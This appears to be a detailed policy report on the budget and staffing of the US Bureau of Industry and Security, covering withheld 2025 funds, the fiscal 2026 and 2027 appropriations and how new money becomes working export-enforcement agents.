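A company or advocacy group that sued to have the $20 million released to BIS would therefore have had difficulty winning, even if its case was strong on the merits.

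### Letters about the bureau

Collins and Murray wrote about Congress's powers and did not mention BIS. On 26 March, six Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, wrote specifically about the bureau. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Elizabeth Warren, Andy Kim, Ruben Gallego, Jack Reed, Chris Van Hollen and Mark Warner called the decision illegal and warned that it amounted to declaring "open season on U.S. technology". They noted that the administration had added dozens of names to the Entity List that week, which meant more work for the bureau.

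The senators gave OMB one day to answer five questions. They asked for its legal reasoning, any analysis of the effect on BIS, its correspondence with the Commerce Department, its contacts with companies and foreign governments, and the planned cuts to staff and spending. The senators had no information on what the bureau would cut. The White House, OMB and BIS did not respond to questions from the trade press, according to Export Compliance Daily's *More Senators Criticize Administration's BIS Funding Cut* (2025).

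The letter put the cut at 12 percent, apparently because the senators divided the $20 million by the $171 million that remained. Their press release the next day used the correct figure of 10.5 percent.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy group led by the former congressman Brad Carson, wrote to Vought, Lutnick and Kessler on 31 March. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) reports that the group called the bureau's work "more critical now than ever" and cited reports that BIS had only two inspection officers for all of China. The bureau's fiscal 2025 request had priced new posts abroad at about $1.3 million each, so $20 million would have covered about 15 of them for a year.

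### What happened to the money

There is no sign that the White House ever released the $20 million. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* still counted it as cut in July 2025. In the same decision, Trump refused construction money for the National Science Foundation, which was not restored either. The American Institute of Physics later said the White House had canceled that money for fiscal 2025.

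This evidence is weaker than an official account of the bureau's spending would be. The bureau's fiscal 2026 submission has columns for 2024 and 2026 but not 2025. OMB's apportionment records would normally have shown how much money it released, but OMB took down the public website that carried them. House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Letters to the Trump Administration* dates the removal to 24 March, the day of Vought's memorandum. Agencies also had to send Congress plans for spending their 2025 money, and Government Executive (2025) reported in May that DeLauro and Murray were demanding more detailed plans.

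It is also unknown what BIS cut. The bureau had about $172 million to use in fiscal 2025, including $1.1 million left over from fiscal 2024. That was 14 percent less than the $200.3 million it had committed the year before. The drop was larger than the 10.5 percent cut in its new funding, to $171.0 million, because the bureau had already spent most of its savings. It had estimated that its existing programs would cost $209 million in fiscal 2025.

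Because the money was withheld partway through the fiscal year, the cut fell entirely on the remaining months. If BIS had been spending evenly at the full rate until 24 March, it had about $79 million left for the remaining 190 days. That is equivalent to $153 million a year, 20 percent below the planned rate.

The bureau does not seem to have responded with large layoffs, since it had more staff in fiscal 2025 than two years earlier. It may have saved money by leaving jobs unfilled, delaying contracts and traveling less, as it had planned to do in earlier years when money was tight, but no published breakdown confirms this.

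### Two baselines for fiscal 2025

The decision left BIS with two budget figures for fiscal 2025, the $191.0 million that Congress enacted and the $171.0 million that the bureau could use. An increase for fiscal 2026 is $20 million larger when measured from the lower figure.

| Fiscal 2026 figure | Increase from $191.0 million | Increase from $171.0 million |
|---|---|---|
| Request and House committee bill: $303 million | $112 million (59%) | $132 million (77%) |
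| Senate committee bill: $211 million | $20 million (10%) | $40 million (23%) |
| Enacted level: $235 million | $44 million (23%) | $64 million (37%) |

In its submission, the bureau gives the increase as $112 million because it compares the request with the fiscal 2024 level, which was also $191.0 million. Export Compliance Daily reports both versions of the increase.

The $191.0 million baseline is better for judging what Congress decided, since Congress never voted for a cut. Starting from $171.0 million gives a better estimate of how much more the bureau could spend in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2025. But $20 million of that increase only replaced money the White House had withheld, so the lower baseline overstates the bureau's longer-term growth.

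## The Trump administration's requests for 2026 and 2027 and the response of Congress

The second Trump administration asked Congress for $303 million for BIS in fiscal 2026, which would have been the largest increase in the bureau's history. Congress provided $235 million. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $450 million. Both appropriations committees have supported most or all of that, but as of 8 December 2026 Congress had not passed a full-year law, and the bureau was still funded at its 2026 rate.

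| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous year's enacted level | $191.0 million | $235.0 million |
| Request | $303.0 million | $450.0 million |
| House committee | $303.0 million | $450.0 million |
| Senate committee | $211.0 million | $414.2 million |
| Enacted level | $235.0 million | None yet |

The House committee proposed the full increase that the administration requested both times. The Senate committee proposed 18 percent of the requested increase in 2025 and 83 percent in 2026.

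### The request for fiscal 2026

The administration requested 830 positions for fiscal 2026, 245 more than the bureau had. Of the $112 million increase, $106 million was for Export Enforcement, which would have grown from $86.0 million to $192.0 million. The other $6 million was for 19 engineers and scientists to make license determinations for the new agents' cases. The request included no cuts, and no new money for ordinary licensing work or the program on foreign communications technology.

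Most of the new enforcement staff would have been special agents in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it also planned to add 18 Export Control Officers to the 12 it had abroad, in ten cities including Beijing, Dubai and Singapore.

Earlier requests had first added money for the higher costs of existing programs. This one added only the new staff to the fiscal 2024 budget, so the bureau would have had to cover two years of higher costs from the $303 million. The $106 million left some room for this, since it came to about $469,000 for each new position, compared with an average cost of about $432,000 per enforcement employee in fiscal 2023, and many of the recruits would have been on the payroll for only part of the year.

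The bureau also classified the whole increase as defense spending. Its defense funding would have risen by $121.8 million, more than the total increase, because its nondefense funding would have fallen by about $10 million. This may have made the request easier to fit into a spending bill, because appropriators keep separate totals for the two categories. The split also explains some conflicting figures for the increase. *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*, an endorsement of the request from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, seems to take its number from the defense increase.

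Kessler defended the request before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 12 June 2025. Axios reported that he presented the money as a matter of national security in the AI race, while the administration was seeking steep cuts at most other agencies.

### Why the House and Senate disagreed

The Senate committee gave BIS $92 million less than the House committee did, although its bill had more regular spending overall ($79.7 billion, compared with $76.8 billion in the House bill).

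The House Appropriations Committee offset its increase for BIS by accepting deep cuts elsewhere. It cut the budget of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that promotes exports and investigates unfair imports, by $191 million, to the level the administration wanted. That cut alone was much larger than the increase for BIS. The committee wrote in its *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) that it was limiting increases to "key national interests", including countering China. BIS is first on its list of three priority agencies, with an increase of 59 percent. The other two, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the federal prisons, got 9 and 6 percent.

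The Senate committee rejected many of the administration's cuts, which left less for new priorities. It voted 19–10 for its bill on 17 July 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). In its report, the committee praises the bureau's enforcement against Russia and warns about smuggled AI chips, so its lower figure of $211 million does not look like opposition to export controls. The committee does not explain in the report why it chose that figure.

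The committee may have doubted that BIS could use the money well. The bureau was asking for 245 more positions while it still had vacancies to fill. The committee was also unhappy with the Commerce Department as a whole. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025) criticizes the department for failing to provide a substantive plan for spending its 2025 money. In response, the committee restricted the department's freedom to transfer funds.

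The final law was closer to the Senate's approach. It gave BIS $235 million, about a quarter of the way from the Senate figure to the House figure. The Commerce Department as a whole received $11.1 billion, 7 percent more than in fiscal 2025, although the administration had requested a 13 percent cut, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

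### What the 2026 law paid for

Kessler's July 2026 testimony gives the enforcement share of the $235 million, which shows where Congress made its reduction. In the last row, the totals for the 2026 law and the 2027 request come from different sources, and the 2026 total is an estimate based on the increases in the 2027 request.

| | 2024 law | 2026 request | 2026 law | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
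| Export Enforcement | $86 million | $192 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Rest of the bureau | $105 million | $111 million | $113 million | $149 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 473 | 299 | 669 |
| All positions | 585 | 830 | About 630 | 1,077 |

Enforcement received $70 million less than the administration had requested for it, and the rest of the bureau received about $2 million more. Enforcement still got $36 million of the $44 million increase over the 2024 level.

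That was about a third of the money requested for enforcement, but it paid for only 52 of the 226 requested positions, less than a quarter. This was probably because there was no allowance for higher costs, which the bureau had to pay before it could add anyone.

Overseas posts did comparatively well. The bureau had asked to go from 12 officers to 30, and Kessler's baseline for fiscal 2026 is 25.

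The money also came with instructions. Committee reports tell agencies what to do with their funding, and negotiators usually let those directions stand unless the explanatory statement for the final law overrides them. The Senate committee wanted a good deal of paperwork from BIS:

- within 15 days, a briefing on how a rule on firearms exports affected American manufacturers
- within 30 days, a briefing on a rule covering flow cytometers, which are machines for analyzing cells
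- within 120 days, a framework for paying whistleblowers who report export violations
- within 180 days, reports on Russia controls, Chinese makers of laser sensors, foreign-made power inverters and the effect of tariffs on defense suppliers, plus a plan for protecting American plant-breeding technology

The committee also told BIS to continue teaching companies, especially small and medium-sized ones, about export rules. It did not reserve any of the money for chip controls or set a number of agents. Most of the work it assigned would presumably go to the bureau's policy and licensing staff, to whom the administration had offered almost nothing in its request.

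BIS also could not freely move money between programs. The Senate version required 30 days' notice to Congress before an agency shifted more than $500,000 or 5 percent of a program, whichever was less. The House version required 15 days' notice and had a 10 percent threshold.

### The shutdown and the late start

BIS mainly lost working time in the 42-day funding gap of autumn 2025. The gap did not reduce its fiscal 2026 funding, because the January law covered the whole year. Furloughed federal employees receive back pay, so the government eventually paid for six weeks of license processing that largely did not happen. The gap probably disrupted investigations less, because criminal investigators generally keep working during a shutdown, although they still depend on engineers and other colleagues who may have been furloughed.

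The delay also made the increase harder to spend. When the President signed the law on 23 January 2026, 114 days of the fiscal year had passed. If BIS had been spending at the old rate of $191 million a year, it would have had about $175 million left for the remaining 251 days. To spend all of that by 30 September, it would have had to raise its rate of spending by about a third immediately. BIS did not have to meet that deadline for all the money, because part of its funding does not expire, but the delay pushed at least some of the planned growth toward fiscal 2027.

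### The request for fiscal 2027

The administration requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, 91.5 percent more than the 2026 level. The Budget of the U.S. Government again described the increase as the largest in the bureau's history.

The bureau would have 1,077 positions in total, an increase of about 448. Some accounts mistake the total for the increase. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, for example, refers to "the addition of 1,077 full-time employee positions". The breakdown below combines figures from Kessler, Roll Call and *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) by Sheppard Mullin, a law firm that advises exporters.

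| Increase | Funding | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Special agents, officers abroad and support specialists | $151.9 million | 313 |
| Engineers and technical experts for enforcement | $11.7 million | 38 |
| Section 232 tariff investigations | $19.8 million | 40 |
| Enforcement analysts and all other increases | $31.6 million | 57 |
| Total | $215.0 million | 448 |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the others. Besides the analysts, it probably includes higher costs for existing staff, which the 2026 request had left out.

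The 313 positions in the first row are 290 agents and 23 support specialists. The administration also wants to increase the number of enforcement officials abroad from 25 to 65, and it is not clear which of the requested positions include those 40 posts. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, which quotes the bureau's budget submission, lists the 290 agents as domestic. But the agents, support specialists and analysts add up to 370, exactly the increase in enforcement positions that Kessler gave, so at least some of the overseas posts must be among the 290 agents. If all of them are, the number of agents stationed in the United States would rise by about 250 rather than 290.

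Sources also differ on the money for enforcement. Torres (2026), a trade lawyer, puts it at about $255 million of the request, while Kessler's figure is $301 million. The smaller number may include only what the bureau classifies as defense spending, which was a similar proportion of the enforcement money in the 2026 request ($158 million of $192 million). Kessler's figure fits the position counts and the previous year's budget, so it is the better one for the whole activity.

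If Congress granted the request, enforcement would have two-thirds of the bureau's budget, up from just over half in fiscal 2026. The request for tariff investigations is much smaller, but it comes to about $495,000 for each of the 40 analysts, compared with about $308,000 for each of the engineers. The tariff money may include contracts or computer systems as well as staff.

### Fiscal 2027 in Congress

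Lutnick testified to the Senate appropriations subcommittee on 22 April 2026 and to its House counterpart the next day. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28, according to the committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill included the full $450 million for BIS.

A Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) draft dated 12 November provides $414,189,000 for the bureau. This is $179 million more than in fiscal 2026, almost exactly the increase that the administration requested for enforcement alone. The committee may have accepted the enforcement increase in full and refused everything else, including the tariff money and the engineers. The match could also be a coincidence, and the draft bill gives only a single sum for the account. If the engineers were left out, BIS would have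 370 more enforcement staff but no additional people to make the determinations that their cases need.

The committee has not clearly explained why it was so much more generous than the year before. It had a somewhat larger total to work with, $81.1 billion instead of $79.7 billion. A large chip-smuggling indictment and the Applied Materials settlement had also come in the meantime. A small change in wording suggests that the committee had started to see the bureau differently. In its 2025 report, the committee wrote that the trade agencies, including BIS, help businesses "get started, compete internationally, and grow". The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds protecting national security to that list.

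Under the Senate draft, only $94 million of the money, or 23 percent, would remain available until spent, compared with 40 percent in the request. The bureau would have to commit the other $320 million by 30 September 2027, and it would have less time to do so if the full-year law is late, as is likely.

### Another stopgap, without an exception for BIS

The current continuing resolution expires on 11 December 2026. On 23 November, the White House sent Congress a 12-page list of programs it wanted to exempt from the usual limits in the next resolution. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports requests for missile defense, submarines, NASA's moon program, wildfires and air traffic control, among others, but does not mention BIS. If BIS is also missing from the full list, the administration chose not to seek early money for an increase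 it had been promoting since April.

House appropriators from both parties introduced a new stopgap bill on 8 December that would run to 19 March 2027. The bill includes full-year funding only for Congress, military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). BIS funding would stay at the fiscal 2026 rate.

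The bill does not appear to make an exception for the bureau. The new exceptions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) follow the order of the annual spending bills. An exception for the bureau would belong between those for agriculture and those for defense, but the only one there is for NASA.

Marcia Smith (2026), in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*, reports that Senate leaders wanted to combine the stopgap with the annual defense policy bill and a farm bill, while House leaders wanted to keep it simple and vote as early as 9 December. It was not clear how the two chambers would agree before the deadline. Without an agreement, BIS would face another shutdown.

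A stopgap to 19 March would give BIS about $109 million for the first 170 days of the fiscal year. If Congress then passed the Senate's figure, BIS would have about $211 million of expiring money for the remaining 195 days, equivalent to $394 million a year. It would have to raise its rate of spending by about two-thirds immediately or lose some of the money. The administration's request has a higher total, but the necessary increase would be 28 percent because a larger share of the funds would not expire. BIS is trying to hire several hundred people, so how long it has to spend the money could matter almost as much as the amount.

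The increase for BIS is somewhat uncertain because Democrats take control of the House on 3 January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the new House will have to write its own version. The bureau's funding is not an obvious target for Democrats, several of whom protested when the White House withheld $20 million in 2025. But they are likely to want more money for agencies that the Republican bill would cut, and the bureau's increase has to fit into the same total.

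### The case for the increase

Kessler mainly argues that enforcement staff have more cases and leads than they can handle, and more than investigators at comparable agencies have. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the enforcement unit "should be orders of magnitude larger". The request is modest by that standard, since it would multiply the number of enforcement positions by about 2.2. He also argued that companies used to treat penalties as a cost of doing business and that the bureau has begun to change this.

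Lutnick emphasized China, calling the bureau "the frontline and our key defense" against Chinese attempts to obtain the best American chips, according to Roll Call. He also told appropriators that new agents would bring in more in fines than they cost. Whether they would depends on how one counts the fines.

Outside supporters of a larger budget include groups that often disagree about AI policy. The Heritage Foundation argued in 2025 that a government cutting waste should still spend more on technological security. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger AI safeguards, sent its *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) to the leaders of both appropriations committees on 22 April 2026. In it, Brad Carson cited Justice Department cases in which smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, often through shell companies and intermediaries in countries with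 weak enforcement. He argued that the bureau needs better computer systems and more officers on the ground to stop these networks.

The smuggling cases are good evidence that the bureau needs more capacity abroad, where a shipment can change hands several times after leaving the United States. They are weaker evidence for any particular number of agents, since they also show that existing staff can sometimes catch very large schemes, and nobody knows how many the staff miss. Kessler's breakdown of the request does not mention money for computer systems, so it is unclear how much of Carson's second recommendation the $450 million would fund.

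The $20 million for tariff investigations does nothing to stop chip smuggling, though supporters generally treat the increase as one package. Kessler defended that money on different grounds, arguing that the tariffs have brought new factories and investment to the United States. The case for more agents does not depend on his argument, and the Senate committee had asked in 2025 whether the tariffs were raising costs for defense manufacturers.

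### Licensing and guidance for exporters

The request would add hundreds of people to catch violations, but Sheppard Mullin complains that the bureau's justification does not mention the backlog of license applications or better guidance for companies. The firm tells clients not to expect faster licenses even if Congress provides all the money.

Export Administration had no more positions in fiscal 2024 than in 2016, and it has to review more than 30,000 license applications a year, according to the Heritage Foundation. The 2027 request would add 78 positions there, 38 for technical work on enforcement cases and 40 for tariffs. Apparently none are for processing ordinary license applications.

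Some of this work overlaps. The engineers who support enforcement have the same kind of expertise as those who review applications, so the bureau could perhaps move people between the two when one queue grows. Export Enforcement also does outreach, and its agents visit companies to explain how to protect sensitive technology. It counted more than 3,000 "outreach, liaison, and direct-action activities" in one recent year. But a company that is unsure whether it has broken a rule may not want to discuss it with a criminal investigator.

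In its 2026 submission, the administration planned to reduce the need for licenses through a "leaner" Export Administration that would drop unnecessary requirements and concentrate on the riskiest transactions. That would be a reasonable alternative to hiring if the number of requirements fell. But Kessler has also criticized earlier officials for "rubber-stamping" licenses, and more careful review takes longer. New rules also add work. In June 2026, Sheppard Mullin warned of a rule, then due to take effect on 9 November, that would extend Entity List restrictions to affiliates of the listed companies. Exporters would have to find out who owns their customers, and many would presumably ask BIS for help.

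More money would not solve the whole problem. Sheppard Mullin mentions reports that BIS told its licensing staff not to discuss cases informally with applicants and put some applications on hold in 2025 without explanation. If those reports are accurate, exporters lack guidance partly because of decisions by the bureau's leaders. The Commerce Department agreed with GAO's recommendations to plan its workforce for the long term and to give the other agencies that review licenses access to all the relevant information. Sharing that information requires little new funding, and long-term planning would help Congress judge whether the bureau has the right mix of investigators, engineers and licensing officers.

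The critics have a good case for adjusting the request, though not necessarily for rejecting it. Forty more licensing staff would cost about $12 million, or 6 percent of the increase, if each position cost as much as an engineer's. Clearer rules would also help enforcement, because agents would spend less time on companies that made honest mistakes. But faster licensing does little to stop smugglers, because they don't apply for licenses.

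### Policy choices

A different objection is that the government's decisions about what to control matter more than how many people enforce the controls. The administration has allowed some sales of advanced chips to China that agents would otherwise have had to prevent, although Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any of its H200 chips there. The administration also withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation on AI chip exports worldwide.

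Gaps in the rules also limit what additional agents can do. Until recently, Chinese companies could legally use advanced American chips by renting them in data centers outside China. The Commerce Department issued a rule in response in November 2026, as Dille (2026) reports in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Exporters now need licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

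Kessler also attributes much of the rise in penalties to the administration's tougher approach. The rise began in 2025, when BIS had less money than the year before, which suggests that the bureau's leaders can change enforcement results without a larger budget, at least for a while. This evidence is not conclusive, because large cases take years and earlier budgets paid for much of the work.

The case for $450 million depends partly on what the administration intends to keep controlling, since enforcement staff are more valuable when controls are stricter and have less to protect when the government permits more sales. The new data center rule will require staff to review license applications, investigate violations and check how customers abroad are using the chips. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved several export control bills, some of them about advanced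 chips.

### Cuts at other Commerce agencies

BIS is one of the few parts of the Commerce Department that the administration wants to expand. The administration's 2027 request would cut the department's budget by 12 percent, to $9.7 billion. That total includes $600 million for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which would move from the Labor Department; without it, the cut is 18 percent. The Economic Development Administration and the Minority Business Development Agency would close, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lose more than half of its funding.

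These cuts are far larger than needed to pay for the increase at BIS. Apart from BIS and the transferred statistics bureau, the department would lose about $2.2 billion, ten times the increase for export controls. Congress could also provide much of that increase without the cuts. The Senate draft would give BIS 92 percent of its request while keeping the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration near its current $6.2 billion and the Minority Business Development Agency at $50 million.

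The administration's proposed cut to the International Trade Administration, from $582 million to $440 million, bears directly on export controls because the agency runs the U.S. Export Assistance Centers. The Senate committee told BIS to work with these centers when it explains the rules to smaller companies. The House bill accepts the cut, while the Senate draft would raise the agency's funding to $590 million. Under the House bill, BIS could have more than twice as many enforcement staff while companies get less help from the trade agency in understanding the rules.

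## How many special agents there are and how money becomes agents

BIS had about 150 special agents in 2025, up from roughly 100 a decade earlier. Congress paid for more in the fiscal 2026 law, and the bureau has been hiring, but it does not seem to have published a new count. The bureau also lost nearly a fifth of its total staff between 2024 and the spring of 2026, so some of the new agents may only be replacing people who left.

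### Agent numbers since 2010

Officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations have put the number of special agents at 150. In *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*, Axelrod (2024) said the unit had about 150 agents and 40 analysts. In 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the same number of agents in its fiscal 2026 submission.

The size of Export Enforcement as a whole gives a rough idea of how many agents it had in earlier years. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) reports that 52 of the bureau's 585 positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024, with the vacancies spread evenly across its main parts. That would leave 225 to 230 people in Export Enforcement, about two-thirds of them agents. The estimates below assume that agents made up a similar or slightly lower share in earlier years.

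| Fiscal year | Export Enforcement positions | Export Enforcement FTEs | Special agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 171 | 169 | About 105 (estimate) |
| 2016 | 199 | 161 | About 100 (estimate) |
| 2023 | 247 | 203 | About 130 (estimate) |
| 2024–25 | 247 | – | About 150 |
| 2026 | 299 | – | – |

In the first row, the positions are for 2013 and the FTEs are for 2014. Export Enforcement's budget was around $40 million in both fiscal 2011 and fiscal 2014, so it probably had a little over 100 agents at the start of the decade too. Any of these estimates could be off by 10 or 20 agents, because the mix of agents, analysts and office staff may have changed.

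Most of the growth came after 2016, part of it through temporary jobs. According to GAO, the supplemental appropriation after Russia's invasion of Ukraine gave BIS $22 million to spend by September 2024. BIS used some of it to create 57 temporary positions and later moved 56 of them into vacant permanent positions, 26 in Export Enforcement and 30 in Export Administration. The 26 positions in the bureau's own account of the supplemental may be only the enforcement share. This was a sensible way to hire in an emergency, but it worked only because the bureau had so many vacancies.

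### Why published counts differ

Export Enforcement had 247 positions and 203 full-time equivalents in fiscal 2023. Both figures include analysts, managers, office staff and the people who enforce the antiboycott rules, as well as special agents. One article can therefore report that BIS has "about 250 enforcement staff" and another that it has 150 agents, and both can be right.

Planned staffing figures can also be mistaken for actual ones. The bureau's submission lists 240 full-time equivalents in Export Enforcement for fiscal 2024. If only 225 to 230 people worked there at the end of that year, after a period of growth, the average for the year is very unlikely to have been 240.

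The job titles also overlap. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CRIMINAL INVESTIGATOR Job in Washington, DC* (2026) advertised a post in the division of Export Control Officers, so at least some of the officers who check shipments abroad are criminal investigators. They work in the Office of Enforcement Analysis rather than in the Office of Export Enforcement with the other agents. The overlap may be why the 290 agents in the fiscal 2027 request seem to include some overseas posts.

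Some counts include agents that Congress has not yet funded. In June 2026, Sheppard Mullin wrote of "nearly 300 new agents coming online", but that was the number in the budget request, and BIS still has no money for them.

The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, also have agents who investigate illegal exports, in addition to the bureau's 150. Axelrod described a joint strike force on advanced technology that brought agents from BIS and three other agencies together with prosecutors in 17 locations. But agents at the other agencies answer to their own managers, who can move them to other work.

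### Where the agents work

The bureau's agents are spread thinly across the country. The fiscal 2026 submission lists these postings, besides headquarters in Washington:

| Type of posting | Places |
|---|---|
| Field offices | Boston, Chicago, Dallas, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, Phoenix, San Jose, Washington |
| Smaller "resident" offices | Atlanta, Houston, Portland |
| Desks at FBI offices | West: Las Vegas, Sacramento, Salt Lake City, San Diego, Seattle; Midwest: Cincinnati, Minneapolis, St. Louis; South: Charlotte, Memphis, Savannah, Tampa; Northeast: New Haven, Pittsburgh |
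| Desks at Defense Criminal Investigative Service offices | Denver, San Antonio |
| Desks at HSI offices | Baltimore, Detroit |

That makes 30 postings for about 150 people, or five each on average. The field offices presumably have most of the agents, which would leave only one or two at many of the desks. A resignation could then leave a city without anyone from BIS until the bureau found a replacement.

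Sharing offices saves BIS the cost of opening its own and places its agents next to investigators who may have more staff and better access to intelligence. It has also let BIS expand gradually. By 2025, BIS had agents in Arizona, Georgia, Ohio and Oregon, where the Obama administration had wanted to open offices but Congress had not funded them. The agents in Ohio worked from an FBI office.

The smaller postings can matter for stopping chip smuggling. *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026) cites recent indictments and arrests over AI chips in the Southern District of Texas, which includes Houston, and the Middle District of Florida, which includes Tampa. BIS has only a resident office in Houston and a desk at the FBI in Tampa. Agents from other offices may have done much of the work, but smugglers evidently also operate away from the bureau's main field offices.

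### Officers posted abroad

In mid-2025, BIS had 12 Export Control Officers, in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. A House bill reproduced on congress.wiki gives 11 as of 2025, and the difference may be a single vacancy. The listed posts were not always filled, and Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS had not filled vacancies for officers in China.

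Export Control Officers do most of the checks on where exported goods have gone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries, about 88 percent of them by these officers. That is about 135 a year for each of 12 officers, or more than two a week, often in several countries. All but 54 of the checks took place after delivery, when the bureau could no longer stop the shipment.

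Special agents made short trips to do some of the remaining 220 or so checks, which took them away from investigations at home. More officers abroad could therefore free some of the agents' time, although those officers would also find more violations for the agents to investigate.

It is unclear whether all 25 overseas officials in Kessler's fiscal 2026 baseline were in place by July 2026 or whether the number includes posts that BIS was still filling.

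Posts abroad cost more than most jobs in the United States. The bureau's fiscal 2026 submission allots $19.5 million to "overseas enforcement", nearly double the $10.0 million in the previous year's request. The $19.5 million comes to about $650,000 for each of the 30 officers that BIS planned for fiscal 2026. The appropriations law lets the bureau pay for medical coverage for the families of staff abroad, and the bureau presumably also has to pay for housing, moves and embassy space.

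The $1.3 million per added position in the fiscal 2025 request overstates the cost of a new officer, because part of that money was for existing posts in Finland and Taiwan. The 65 officials the administration wants abroad would cost about $42 million a year at $650,000 each.

### From an appropriation to a working agent

New money takes a long time to produce investigations. The times below are typical for federal agencies, and BIS may be faster or slower.

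| Step | Typical time | What can shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to hire | A few weeks after a full-year law | Preparing job notices in advance |
| Recruitment | About three months | A short application period |
| Security clearance | Several months, sometimes most of a year | A clearance from a previous job |
| Academy | About 12 weeks, plus any wait for a place | Earlier training at another agency |
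| Field experience | A year or two | Previous work on export cases |

Although some steps can overlap, someone new to law enforcement would probably need about a year from the job notice to the first case.

After a new law funds agents, BIS can't hire them until OMB releases the money and the bureau has a position for each recruit. The Commerce Department may also have to approve the hire. Under a continuing resolution, BIS can fill positions that the previous year's law funded, but it has no money for the additional positions in a pending request.

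Stopgap funding also makes it harder for BIS to keep the staff it has just hired. An agent who joined on 1 July 2026 cost BIS three months' pay in fiscal 2026 but will cost twelve in fiscal 2027. If funding stays at the 2026 rate, BIS has to find the other nine months' pay elsewhere in its budget.

A hiring freeze can stop the process even when there is money. President Trump froze civilian hiring across the government on 20 January 2025 and extended the freeze until October. He exempted national security and public safety jobs, so BIS could probably still hire agents, but the engineers and office staff who support them were less certain to qualify for the exemption. A government shutdown began on 1 October, before the freeze ended, and probably stopped most recruitment for another month.

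Recruitment can be fairly quick. The April 2026 notice was open to the public for only one week. It was for a permanent job at grade 14, the second-highest grade on the main federal pay scale, so the bureau was presumably looking for an experienced investigator. Federal agencies generally can't appoint criminal investigators aged 37 or older unless those applicants have already served in a similar job, which further limits the pool of candidates.

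Recruits then need a security clearance, because agents use classified intelligence to find suspicious buyers. Background investigators look into each recruit's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. An agency can sometimes let recruits start on an interim clearance, but they may not be able to see everything relevant to a case.

Most new federal investigators attend a basic course of about 12 weeks at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers in Georgia, where they learn to interview witnesses, carry out searches and use firearms. BIS shares the academy with dozens of other agencies, so a large hiring campaign at one of them, such as the recent one for immigration officers, can make places harder to get. BIS agents also have to learn the export regulations, which the basic course covers little, if at all.

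Field experience is the hardest step to speed up. A chip-smuggling case can involve shell companies in several countries, technical arguments about what a product can do, and evidence that a foreign government may not want to share. New agents probably need at least a year or two before leading such a case. Until then, experienced agents have to supervise them, which leaves less time for their own cases. The 193 new agents in the fiscal 2026 request would have outnumbered the 150 who would have had to train them, so casework might have slowed at first.

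BIS can avoid much of the delay by hiring investigators from other agencies, who may already have clearances and academy training. This is probably how some agents were able to start quickly in 2026. But if these hires come from FBI or HSI teams that also work on export cases, the government as a whole gains fewer export investigators than BIS does.

BIS has been optimistic in its budget documents about how quickly it can hire. In the fiscal 2026 request, it expected 226 new enforcement positions to add 176 full-time equivalents in the first year, which is equivalent to all 226 people starting work around 20 December. Congress did not pass the funding law until January. Even if BIS had filled the 52 positions it received on the day after the President signed the law, they would have added only about 36 full-time equivalents that year, or 13 if everyone had started on 1 July.

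The timing could be worse for fiscal 2027. Suppose the next stopgap lasts until 19 March 2027, Congress then passes a full-year law, and BIS advertises the jobs the next day. After 100 days of recruitment and 12 weeks at the academy, with no wait for a clearance or a place on the course, a recruit with no previous experience would be ready in late September, a few days before the fiscal year ends. Most such recruits would therefore start work on cases in fiscal 2028.

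### What a position costs

Dividing money by positions gives quite different answers depending on which money one uses.

| Basis | Amount | Positions | Per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 enforcement budget | $86.0 million | 247 | $348,000 |
| Increase requested for fiscal 2026 | $106.0 million | 226 | $469,000 |
| Fiscal 2026 enforcement budget | $122 million | 299 | $408,000 |
| Increase Congress provided from 2024 to 2026 | $36 million | 52 | $692,000 |
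| Increase requested for fiscal 2027 | $179 million | 370 | $484,000 |

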